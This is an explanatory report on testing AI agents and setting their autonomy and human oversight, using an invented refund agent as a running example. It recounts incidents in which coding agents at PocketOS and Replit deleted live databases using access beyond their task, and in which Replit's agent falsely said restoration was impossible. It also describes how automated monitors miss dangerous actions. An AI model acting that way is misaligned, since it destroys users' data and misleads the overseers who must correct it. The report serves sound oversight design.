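*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a METR experiment from early 2025, is the best-known evidence for this. Sixteen software developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a 50/50 random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with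 AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast reductions of 39% and 38%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and in February 2026 *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explained why the method no longer worked. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment tended to miss the work where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once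 found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR has since run a pilot that gave everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

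People's estimates of their gains from AI are much higher than anything METR measured in its two developer experiments. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. As far as METR knows, the 2025 experiment is the only one that measured both the perceived and the actual effect on the same people, so nobody can say how inaccurate these estimates are with current tools.

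The retailer can measure the effect directly by having software randomly assign each new claim to a clerk working alone or a clerk working with the agent. The case system records the time for both, including any time the clerk spends correcting the agent's work. The clerks shouldn't choose which claims go to the agent, because they would probably send it the ones they expect it to handle well, much as METR's developers withheld the tasks they wanted to use AI for.

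### Testing the agent that will be deployed

A trial result applies to the specific combination of model, instructions, tools and surrounding software that was tested. Nubank compared five versions of one agent, which all used GPT-5.2 but differed in things such as prompts and architecture, and treated each as a separate candidate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* says that a claim of reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use.

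Before the trial, the retailer should record the model version, the effort setting, the full instructions, the refund policy, the list of tools with their permissions, and the rules for handing a claim to a clerk. If the supplier moves the agent to a cheaper setting after the trial, or a manager adds a helpful sentence to the instructions, the retailer no longer has results for the agent it is using. A small change may need only a small retest, but someone has to decide which results it could affect.

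In a shadow run, the payment tool records payments without making them, so the run always breaks this rule in one respect, and only the live pilot tests the complete system.

### Teams of agents

Suppliers sometimes divide a job among several agents. At the retailer, one agent might find the order, another judge the photograph and a third make the payment. Testing each agent alone, or a single agent built on the same model, may reveal little about how the agents will behave together.

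*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers handled the same jobs. All the agents ran on the same model. In one job, they built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

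With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another job, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the other four did 12 to 17 points worse as teams. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one job reliably predicted how it would do as a team on another.

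The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the records of each run. In the sepsis job, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software as a whole and to discover that it would harm patients. When they discovered harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The explanation fitted the news job less well.

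Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. Even with this remedy, Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind on the news job.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on jobs built to force a conflict between safety and business goals. Refunds seldom involve such a stark choice, and the size of the gap may be different for the retailer's agents. But those agents could easily fail in the same way. For example, the first agent finds the right order, the second correctly sees a cracked leg, and the third pays the correct price, but none of them checks that the photograph shows the table in the order. The trial should include claims with mismatched photographs and run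 them through the whole team. If the team misses them, the supplier could make one agent responsible for the complete decision, and the retailer could then test whether that helps.

Adding an agent to check the others may help less than expected. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

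### Signs of a weak trial

An executive who had no part in the trial can still look for these signs in the results:

- The results give a percentage without the number of different cases behind it.
- The team dropped cases after seeing the agent's answers, or left out the ones it never finished.
- Somebody picked which cases the agent received.
- The graders knew which decisions were the agent's.
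- The trial had no planned end, and it stopped after a good week.
- The supplier updated the model halfway through, and the results combine both versions.
- Staff repaired the agent's work and nobody recorded their time.
- The agent made no serious mistakes, but nobody tried to provoke one.
- The trial took place in a quiet month, and the agent will start work just before Christmas.
- Nobody can name a result that would have made them reject the agent.

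## Choosing how much the agent may do without approval

A good trial result doesn't settle how much an agent should do on its own. With the same model and error rate, the furniture retailer could let its refund agent pay every claim, have a clerk approve each payment, or use the agent only to look up orders. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. The paper notes that even an agent of modest ability can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

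### Five levels, named after the person's role

Feng and colleagues define their levels by what the agent's user does. The refund examples here are invented, like all the retailer's figures below.

| Level and role | Who does what | What the person can control | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Everything | A clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to find the order |
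| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, and each does part of the work | Can edit the plan and take over any task | The agent checks dates and prices while the clerk talks to the customer |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the person's knowledge and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent asks a clerk whether a scratch counts as damage, then carries on |
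| 4. Approver | The agent involves the person only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Can approve or reject | The agent prepares a $240 refund and waits |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent pays, and a supervisor sees the payment in the day's records |

A higher level isn't necessarily better. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people who are still learning a skill. A new clerk who only approves the agent's decisions may never learn the refund policy. Level 4 suits work with many small decisions, where a mistake does little harm. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions they consider are closed test environments and tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

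Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale whose level 2 is "consultant", meaning an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the person, and the agent leads. A supplier that promises "level 3 autonomy" should therefore explain who plans, who can stop the agent and which actions need approval.

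Companies can also use the levels to decide how closely to control each agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

### Why more autonomy requires more reliability

A person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect can catch some of its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues believe this is how AI coding assistants became widely used despite their imperfect reliability. If nobody checks the work, every mistake takes effect, so they would accept a 90% success rate from some assistants but not from an autonomous system.

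Suppose the refund agent gets 90% of 10,000 monthly claims right, and clerks who check every decision catch 80% of its mistakes. Of the 1,000 mistakes, 200 reach customers. Without the clerks, the agent would have to be right 98% of the time to keep that number at 200. With clerks who caught only half the mistakes, it would have to be right 96% of the time. The less carefully people review the agent's decisions, the more reliable it must be. If clerks approve everything without looking, the agent is effectively operating at level 5 instead of level 4.

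Checking also costs money. On average, a check pays for itself if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes a clerk two minutes and costs $1, and clerks catch 80% of errors. A mistake costs the retailer an average of $50 on a claim under $100 and $300 on a larger claim. If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong in both groups, checking a small claim saves an average of 80 cents, less than the check costs, while checking a large one saves $4.80. The agent could reasonably settle small claims alone, but checking large ones would remain worthwhile until its error rate on them fell to about 0.4%.

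The formula leaves out customers' legal rights, and an average cost is almost no help in judging the risk of a rare disaster. It is reasonable for setting approvals for routine payments, but not for everything the agent can do.

Feng and colleagues suggest a test that could help with the choice. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, then answering its questions, and so on until the agent passes. The retailer could use this to find the least help its agent needs on each type of claim. However, the test would rate an agent as level 5 for succeeding alone, even if its developers had designed it to ask for approval. It seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle, which partly reflects its capability, more than how much its owner has granted. It also treats a wrong $20 refund and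 a wrong $2,000 refund as equal failures.

### Giving different actions different levels

One agent can have different levels of autonomy for different actions, because some actions are riskier than others. For each action, the retailer should consider whether it can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, and how soon somebody would notice the mistake.

These factors affect one another. If the retailer sends refunds immediately, it may struggle to get the money back. If it holds them until the evening, a clerk can cancel a mistaken refund that afternoon, though customers wait slightly longer for their money. The delay only helps if someone checks the refunds before they go out.

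Slow detection also lets a mistake repeat. An agent that misreads one line of the policy might wrongly pay 20 claims a day at $50 each. The retailer would lose $2,000 if a clerk noticed after two days and $30,000 if an auditor noticed after 30. Few customers would report the mistake, since it benefits them.

The retailer might assign its levels as follows:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Possible harm | When would someone notice? | Person's role |
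|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | Small, if the agent can open only that customer's records | At the daily log check | Observer |
| Ask for a photograph | No | A little annoyance | When the customer replies | Observer |
| Pay less than $100 | Until the evening | Less than $100 per order | At the daily check | Observer |
| Pay $100 or more | Until the evening | Possibly thousands of dollars | At the daily check | Approver |
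| Refuse a claim | Yes, if the customer objects | The customer loses money they are owed | Perhaps never | Approver |
| Judge unclear damage | Until the decision goes out | Similar customers get different answers | When somebody compares cases | Consultant |
| Settle an order with several damaged items | Partly | A large wrong payment | During the clerk's work on it | Collaborator |
| Help with an injury complaint | Often not | Serious harm to a customer, or a lawsuit | Perhaps months later | Operator |
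| Edit order or payment records | Perhaps not | Lost or false records | Perhaps at the next audit | None, because the agent has no access |

Refusals need approval even though they move no money. Some customers will give up after a refusal, so the retailer might never learn that the agent was wrong. If the trial indicates that wrong refusals stay within the 0.5% limit, the retailer could let the agent refuse the clearest cases, such as a return that arrives a year late, without approval.

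The fixed $100 limit also spares the agent from having to judge which payments are consequential, which Feng and colleagues warn may be hard.

The levels apply only to the agent as it was when the retailer chose them. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or surroundings, for instance by adding a tool that can alter a database. The retailer can adopt the same rule without a certificate. If the agent becomes able to offer store credit, the retailer should add a row to the table before any customer receives it.

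### How much autonomy organisations grant

In 2025, most organisations gave their agents little autonomy. Pan and colleagues found in a survey that 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 projects they studied closely, developers had set the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

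Several teams limited what their agents could access or change, as well as how long they could run. One agent that investigates software faults can write reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another has the same permissions as the employee who uses it. About half of the surveyed agents mainly served the organisation's own staff, and teams said they started with internal users because mistakes did less harm and experts were nearby.

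The researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks and caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The number of steps is also only a rough measure of autonomy, because a refund agent can send the wrong sum on its third step, while a research agent might read 50 documents without changing anything.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did with agents, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

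Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Another possibility is that people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

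For a broader picture, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.
- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

Claude made these classifications, and when Anthropic checked some of them, it found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

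The 0.8% figure describes the average action, so it offers no reassurance about refunds. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit many files before anything takes effect. Customer service made up no more than a few percent. If the refund agent makes four tool calls per claim and one of them sends money, a quarter of its calls are hard to reverse.

People also appeared to be involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A company that expects people to supervise difficult work more closely may find that they supervise it less.

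### Should agents have more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence comes from Claude Code, where the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests users were making fuller use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

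The evidence is suggestive, but it mostly concerns programming. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable. The study doesn't measure the consequences of the agents' mistakes, and Anthropic benefits commercially when people hand more work to agents. Models have improved considerably since then, so the unused capacity may now be larger, but the retailer can't infer from this how much of it applies to refunds.

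*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares the possible benefits and risks of agents for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Errors can build on one another over many steps, and actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. An agent with enough freedom can also create situations that people did not foresee when they wrote its safeguards. People are also more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

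In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. This shows why an independent check can be invaluable when a mistake would be catastrophic, but it is much weaker evidence for requiring a clerk to approve a $30 refund.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy can bring benefits such as efficiency, but recommend semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. They consider the argument that fully autonomous systems could compensate for human error, but find no clear benefit that requires giving up all control. They argue from reasoning and examples, and don't estimate how often the harms occur. A company could accept that risk rises with autonomy and still decide that, for a particular task, the benefit rises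 faster.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. A refund agent that sends small payments through a fixed tool without approval doesn't meet that definition, even though Feng and colleagues would call the person an observer. Claude Code comes closer when a user approves everything automatically, because it writes and runs new code, though an isolated environment can still limit what that code affects.

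Both sides want people to be able to intervene. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people need good ways to watch an agent and step in. Whether that is enough depends on the action. A programmer can test code before releasing it and discard it if it fails, but a clerk who interrupts an agent after it has made an immediate payment is too late to stop the payment. Anthropic cautions that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower or look different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

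Anthropic's findings give the retailer good reason to test whether each approval still catches enough mistakes to be worth the time it takes, but they don't justify removing approval for payments the retailer can't recover. Mitchell and colleagues' concerns apply most to any proposal to let the agent write its own database commands.

### Access determines how much damage an agent can do

An agent's assigned task may be a poor guide to the harm it can cause. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The Australian Computer Society reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had trouble with a login credential. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, it then deleted a storage area on its own initiative, in nine seconds. PocketOS had given it written safety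 rules. When critics said the company had allowed the agent too much access, Crane replied that the company hadn't given it the access and that the agent had found it.

The agent had found a token, a kind of digital key, on the user's computer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Railway's website allowed customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to that route. Crane and Railway each had an interest in how people divided the blame, but they agree that the agent could use a token unrelated to its task.

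Something similar happened in July 2025, when Replit's programming agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes, as Fortune (2025) reports. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was testing the agent at the time. His company, SaaStr, says its instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters, but thinks the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the live database while developing the software. Lemkin hadn't realised that the test and live versions shared one database.

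The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, and he recovered it himself. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the restore feature. After an accident, people should check the documentation or ask the supplier before they accept what the agent says is possible.

Replit's chief executive responded by announcing automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now tells users that, once they publish an app, further development doesn't directly change its live data. That protection doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

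The two incidents show that assigning an agent a low level of autonomy offers little protection if it can still reach powerful tools. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without approval, which should have made him an approver, but nothing prevented the agent from acting anyway. Watching the agent wouldn't have helped much at PocketOS, since few people could notice and stop a deletion in nine seconds. Both companies got their data back, and two incidents can't show how often agents delete databases.

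Before the refund agent starts work, the retailer should check every password and key the agent could find, as well as those it was meant to have. If an administrator has left a master password in a shared folder, the agent could do anything the administrator can. A tester could log in with the agent's account, search the files it can open, and try to read another customer's order or change a payment record. The agent should have its own short-lived key that works only for the order lookup and the restricted payment tool.

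## Setting oversight that reviewers can carry out

A clerk's approval of refunds protects the furniture retailer only if the clerk can recognise a wrong decision, on the hundredth claim of the day as well as the first. The retailer needs oversight that its staff can keep up, and a way to measure whether it works. It has five main options, which it can combine. As before, all the retailer's figures are invented.

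| Option | Main cost | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A few minutes of a clerk's time for every claim | Mistakes that are visible in the claim, before they take effect | Clerks begin to approve out of habit |
| Approving plans | One longer review for a whole job | A wrong approach, before the work starts | The agent makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan |
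| Handling escalated cases | Skilled time on the hardest claims | Problems that the agent or a fixed rule recognises | Mistakes that the agent doesn't notice never reach a clerk |
| Auditing a sample | Careful checks of a few hundred claims | Repeated mistakes, and the overall error rate | The money may already be gone, and the sample misses rare mistakes |
| Automated checks with escalation | Building and running the check, and a clerk's time on what it flags | Breaches of rules that software can test, on every claim | The check wrongly concludes that somebody authorised the action |

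### Approving each action

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check as the default for most individual and team users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

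The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). The automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053). Having a person review the 116 commands that the check missed would have added little, because the testers caught only six of them.

People also did worse as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance stayed the same.

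In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so a rejection doesn't mean they found a danger. Still, the gap is what one would expect if people think harder about an occasional question that offers a real choice than about a stream of routine ones.

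There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to refund clerks. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. They knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt, so differences between testers could explain part of the decline over a session.

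Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. People may have used the two modes for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference.

Despite these results, Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). The advice is reasonable, because an engineer making one important decision about a system they know can judge it much better than a tester can judge a fiftieth prompt about somebody else's code. The retailer should try to put its clerks in a position like the engineer's by asking them for fewer decisions.

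### Why reviewers miss errors

Independent researchers have also found that people miss many errors in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Of the 71 defects with a usable result, participants fixed 28 (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

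In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants checked the code beyond running the compulsory tests. But only 35 cases included a targeted check that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread the result.

In one of the defects, a program that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer therefore needs to know what could be wrong before an extra check is much use.

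Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for the task. A refund clerk would probably notice a $420 payment for a $240 table, but might well miss a $240 payment on a claim that the policy excludes.

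The same experiment casts doubt on two obvious remedies. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to supply the correct figure after rejecting a wrong one rejected fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. Rejecting a refund should therefore take a clerk about as little effort as approving it, and any explanation should come later. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the retailer might want some sceptics among its reviewers.

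Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites the emissions experiment.

Expertise may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for this bias, and nine found it. The four that didn't all had experts doing tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Experienced refund clerks might therefore do considerably better than paid strangers.

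Reviewers could still trust the system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A refund agent that is right 98% of the time would give clerks even more reason to trust it.

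### Approving plans

Approving a plan takes fewer decisions than approving every action, but people can trust a bad plan because it looks plausible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as making payments and planning trips. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started. Their edits improved one flawed plan, but average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5, because people also made perfect plans worse. Taking part in planning also made the work more mentally demanding. Current agents presumably write better plans, so reviewers would have fewer flaws to fix and more good plans they could make worse.

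A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In one of the trip-planning tasks, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of attempts ended correctly when the agent planned and acted alone, compared with 23% when participants could step in while it carried out the same plan.

Even experienced users may treat an agent's plan as a record of what it did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several judged an agent's work by reading its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. They had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something, because a fix could change other parts.

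Showing reviewers more of the agent's work may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If the retailer buys a better review screen, faster approvals and more confident clerks won't show that the clerks are catching more mistakes.

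Approving a plan is hardly worthwhile for a single refund, because the steps are nearly always the same. It would make more sense after a product recall. The agent might propose how to refund 300 customers who bought a faulty table, and a manager could check who qualifies, how much each should receive and which orders to exclude. Somebody would still need to check a sample of the payments against the plan.

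### Escalations, audits and automated checks

Escalation uses clerks' time efficiently if the right claims reach them. But Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures, so the retailer shouldn't rely only on the agent to flag uncertain claims. Fixed rules can also send a claim to a clerk, for example when a record is missing or the customer has already had a refund on the same order.

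The clerk also needs to be able to change the agent's decision. A clerk who can only approve or reject a $420 refund can't correct it to $240. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's *Bedrock Agents* service separates simple confirmation from "return of control", which lets a person change the details before the agent proceeds.

Escalating more claims can make the system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then tires. The best policy escalated 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, whereas escalating everything let through 57%. The result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, and the study had no human participants, so the retailer can't take its escalation rate from these percentages. But the result does give managers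 a reason not to send every doubtful claim to a clerk as a precaution.

Audits work best against mistakes that repeat. If the agent misreads a policy line and wrongly pays 20 claims a day, an auditor who checks ten of the day's 333 claims at random has a 46% chance of drawing at least one of them on the first day, and a 95% chance within five days. If a different mistake affects only ten claims a month, a monthly sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. The auditor also has to recognise that a sampled payment is wrong.

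An automated check can look at every claim without tiring. Ordinary software can do much of the checking the retailer needs, such as comparing the payment with the order price, confirming the delivery date and looking for an earlier refund. An AI model could check what is harder to turn into fixed rules, such as whether the customer asked for a refund or only for a replacement leg.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how such a check can work. The model that judges an action receives the user's messages and the action itself, but not the agent's explanation, so that explanation can't influence the decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

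The second stage greatly reduces false alarms. In tests on an earlier version, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of actions from real work at Anthropic, nearly all of them harmless, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. If the retailer's check had the same rates on 10,000 refund decisions a month, and clerks took six minutes to review each false alarm, they would spend about 85 hours a month with one stage and four hours with two.

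But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that the check missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. With refunds, the equivalent error might be an agent treating a clerk's approval of one payment as approval for the next. The retailer should therefore test automated monitors with known errors, just as it tests its clerks.

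### What it is worth to review every refund

At the retailer's 2% limit, the agent makes 200 wrong decisions a month, which cost $40,000. If a review takes three minutes and costs $1.50, reviewing all 10,000 decisions costs $15,000. Whether the reviews are worth that depends on the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers notice and correct.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Losses avoided | Result after paying for the reviews |
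|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | $24,000 | $9,000 gained |
| 37.5% | 75 | $15,000 | Break-even |
| 13.6% | About 27 | $5,440 | $9,560 lost |

At 13.6%, the retailer would pay for 500 hours of reviewing and still lose $34,560 to errors. Its total cost of $49,560 would be more than the $40,000 it would lose with no review. It might also feel safer and give the agent more to do.

Full review is harder to justify when the agent makes fewer errors. If the error rate fell to 1%, errors would cost $20,000 a month, and clerks would have to catch 75% of them for review to pay for itself. The clerks would also see half as many errors, which could make it harder for them to stay alert.

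The retailer can do better by reviewing only the larger claims, where a mistake costs an average of $300, compared with $50 for smaller claims. If 6,000 claims are for $100 or more, reviewing them costs $9,000 and, at a 60% catch rate, avoids $21,600 in losses. The $12,600 gain exceeds the $9,000 gain from reviewing every claim, because reviewing the small claims costs $6,000 and avoids only $2,400 in losses. At a 13.6% catch rate, however, even the selective review loses money because it avoids only about $4,900 in losses.

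These calculations leave out customers' legal rights, so they aren't enough to decide which refusals a clerk should approve. They also assume that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, though some participants in the emissions experiment did reject correct figures. If reviewers at the retailer often do the same, reviewing will be worth less than the value in the table.

### How many hours the reviewers need

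If the agent escalates 800 claims a month and each takes a clerk six minutes, the escalations, which are only part of the work, take 80 hours. That is about four hours in each of 20 working days, or roughly half of one clerk's time.

| Work | Number a month | Minutes each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated claims | 800 | 6 | 80 |
| Other payments and refusals that need approval | 6,000 | 3 | 300 |
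| Audited claims | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | | | 410 |

If breaks, training and holidays leave each clerk 120 hours a month for reviewing, the retailer needs four clerks. Handling all 10,000 claims without an agent, at six minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, so the agent saves at most 590 hours a month. An executive who has heard that the agent "handles refunds" may expect it to save nearly all 1,000, so the retailer should present this estimate before approving the budget.

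The 80-hour estimate may also be too low because it uses the six minutes an ordinary claim takes, and escalated claims are likely to be harder. At ten minutes each, they would take 133 hours.

Monthly totals also hide busy days. Suppose escalations double to 80 a day in January, but the retailer still allows four hours a day for them. The queue would grow by 40 claims a day, reaching 200 claims, or 20 hours of work, after a working week. Clerks would then be tempted to catch up by checking claims less closely.

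*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce work faster than people can review it. It can develop well before any visible failure, because reviewers keep approving work and the queue may even get shorter. The retailer should therefore track the number of decisions per clerk as well as the length of the queue. It should also set the software to hold unreviewed claims, even past a deadline, and never approve them automatically.

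### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The retailer can estimate what share of errors its clerks catch by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. It can't calculate this share from ordinary work alone, because it doesn't know about the errors that no clerk caught. If the clerks catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their catch rate is about 60%.

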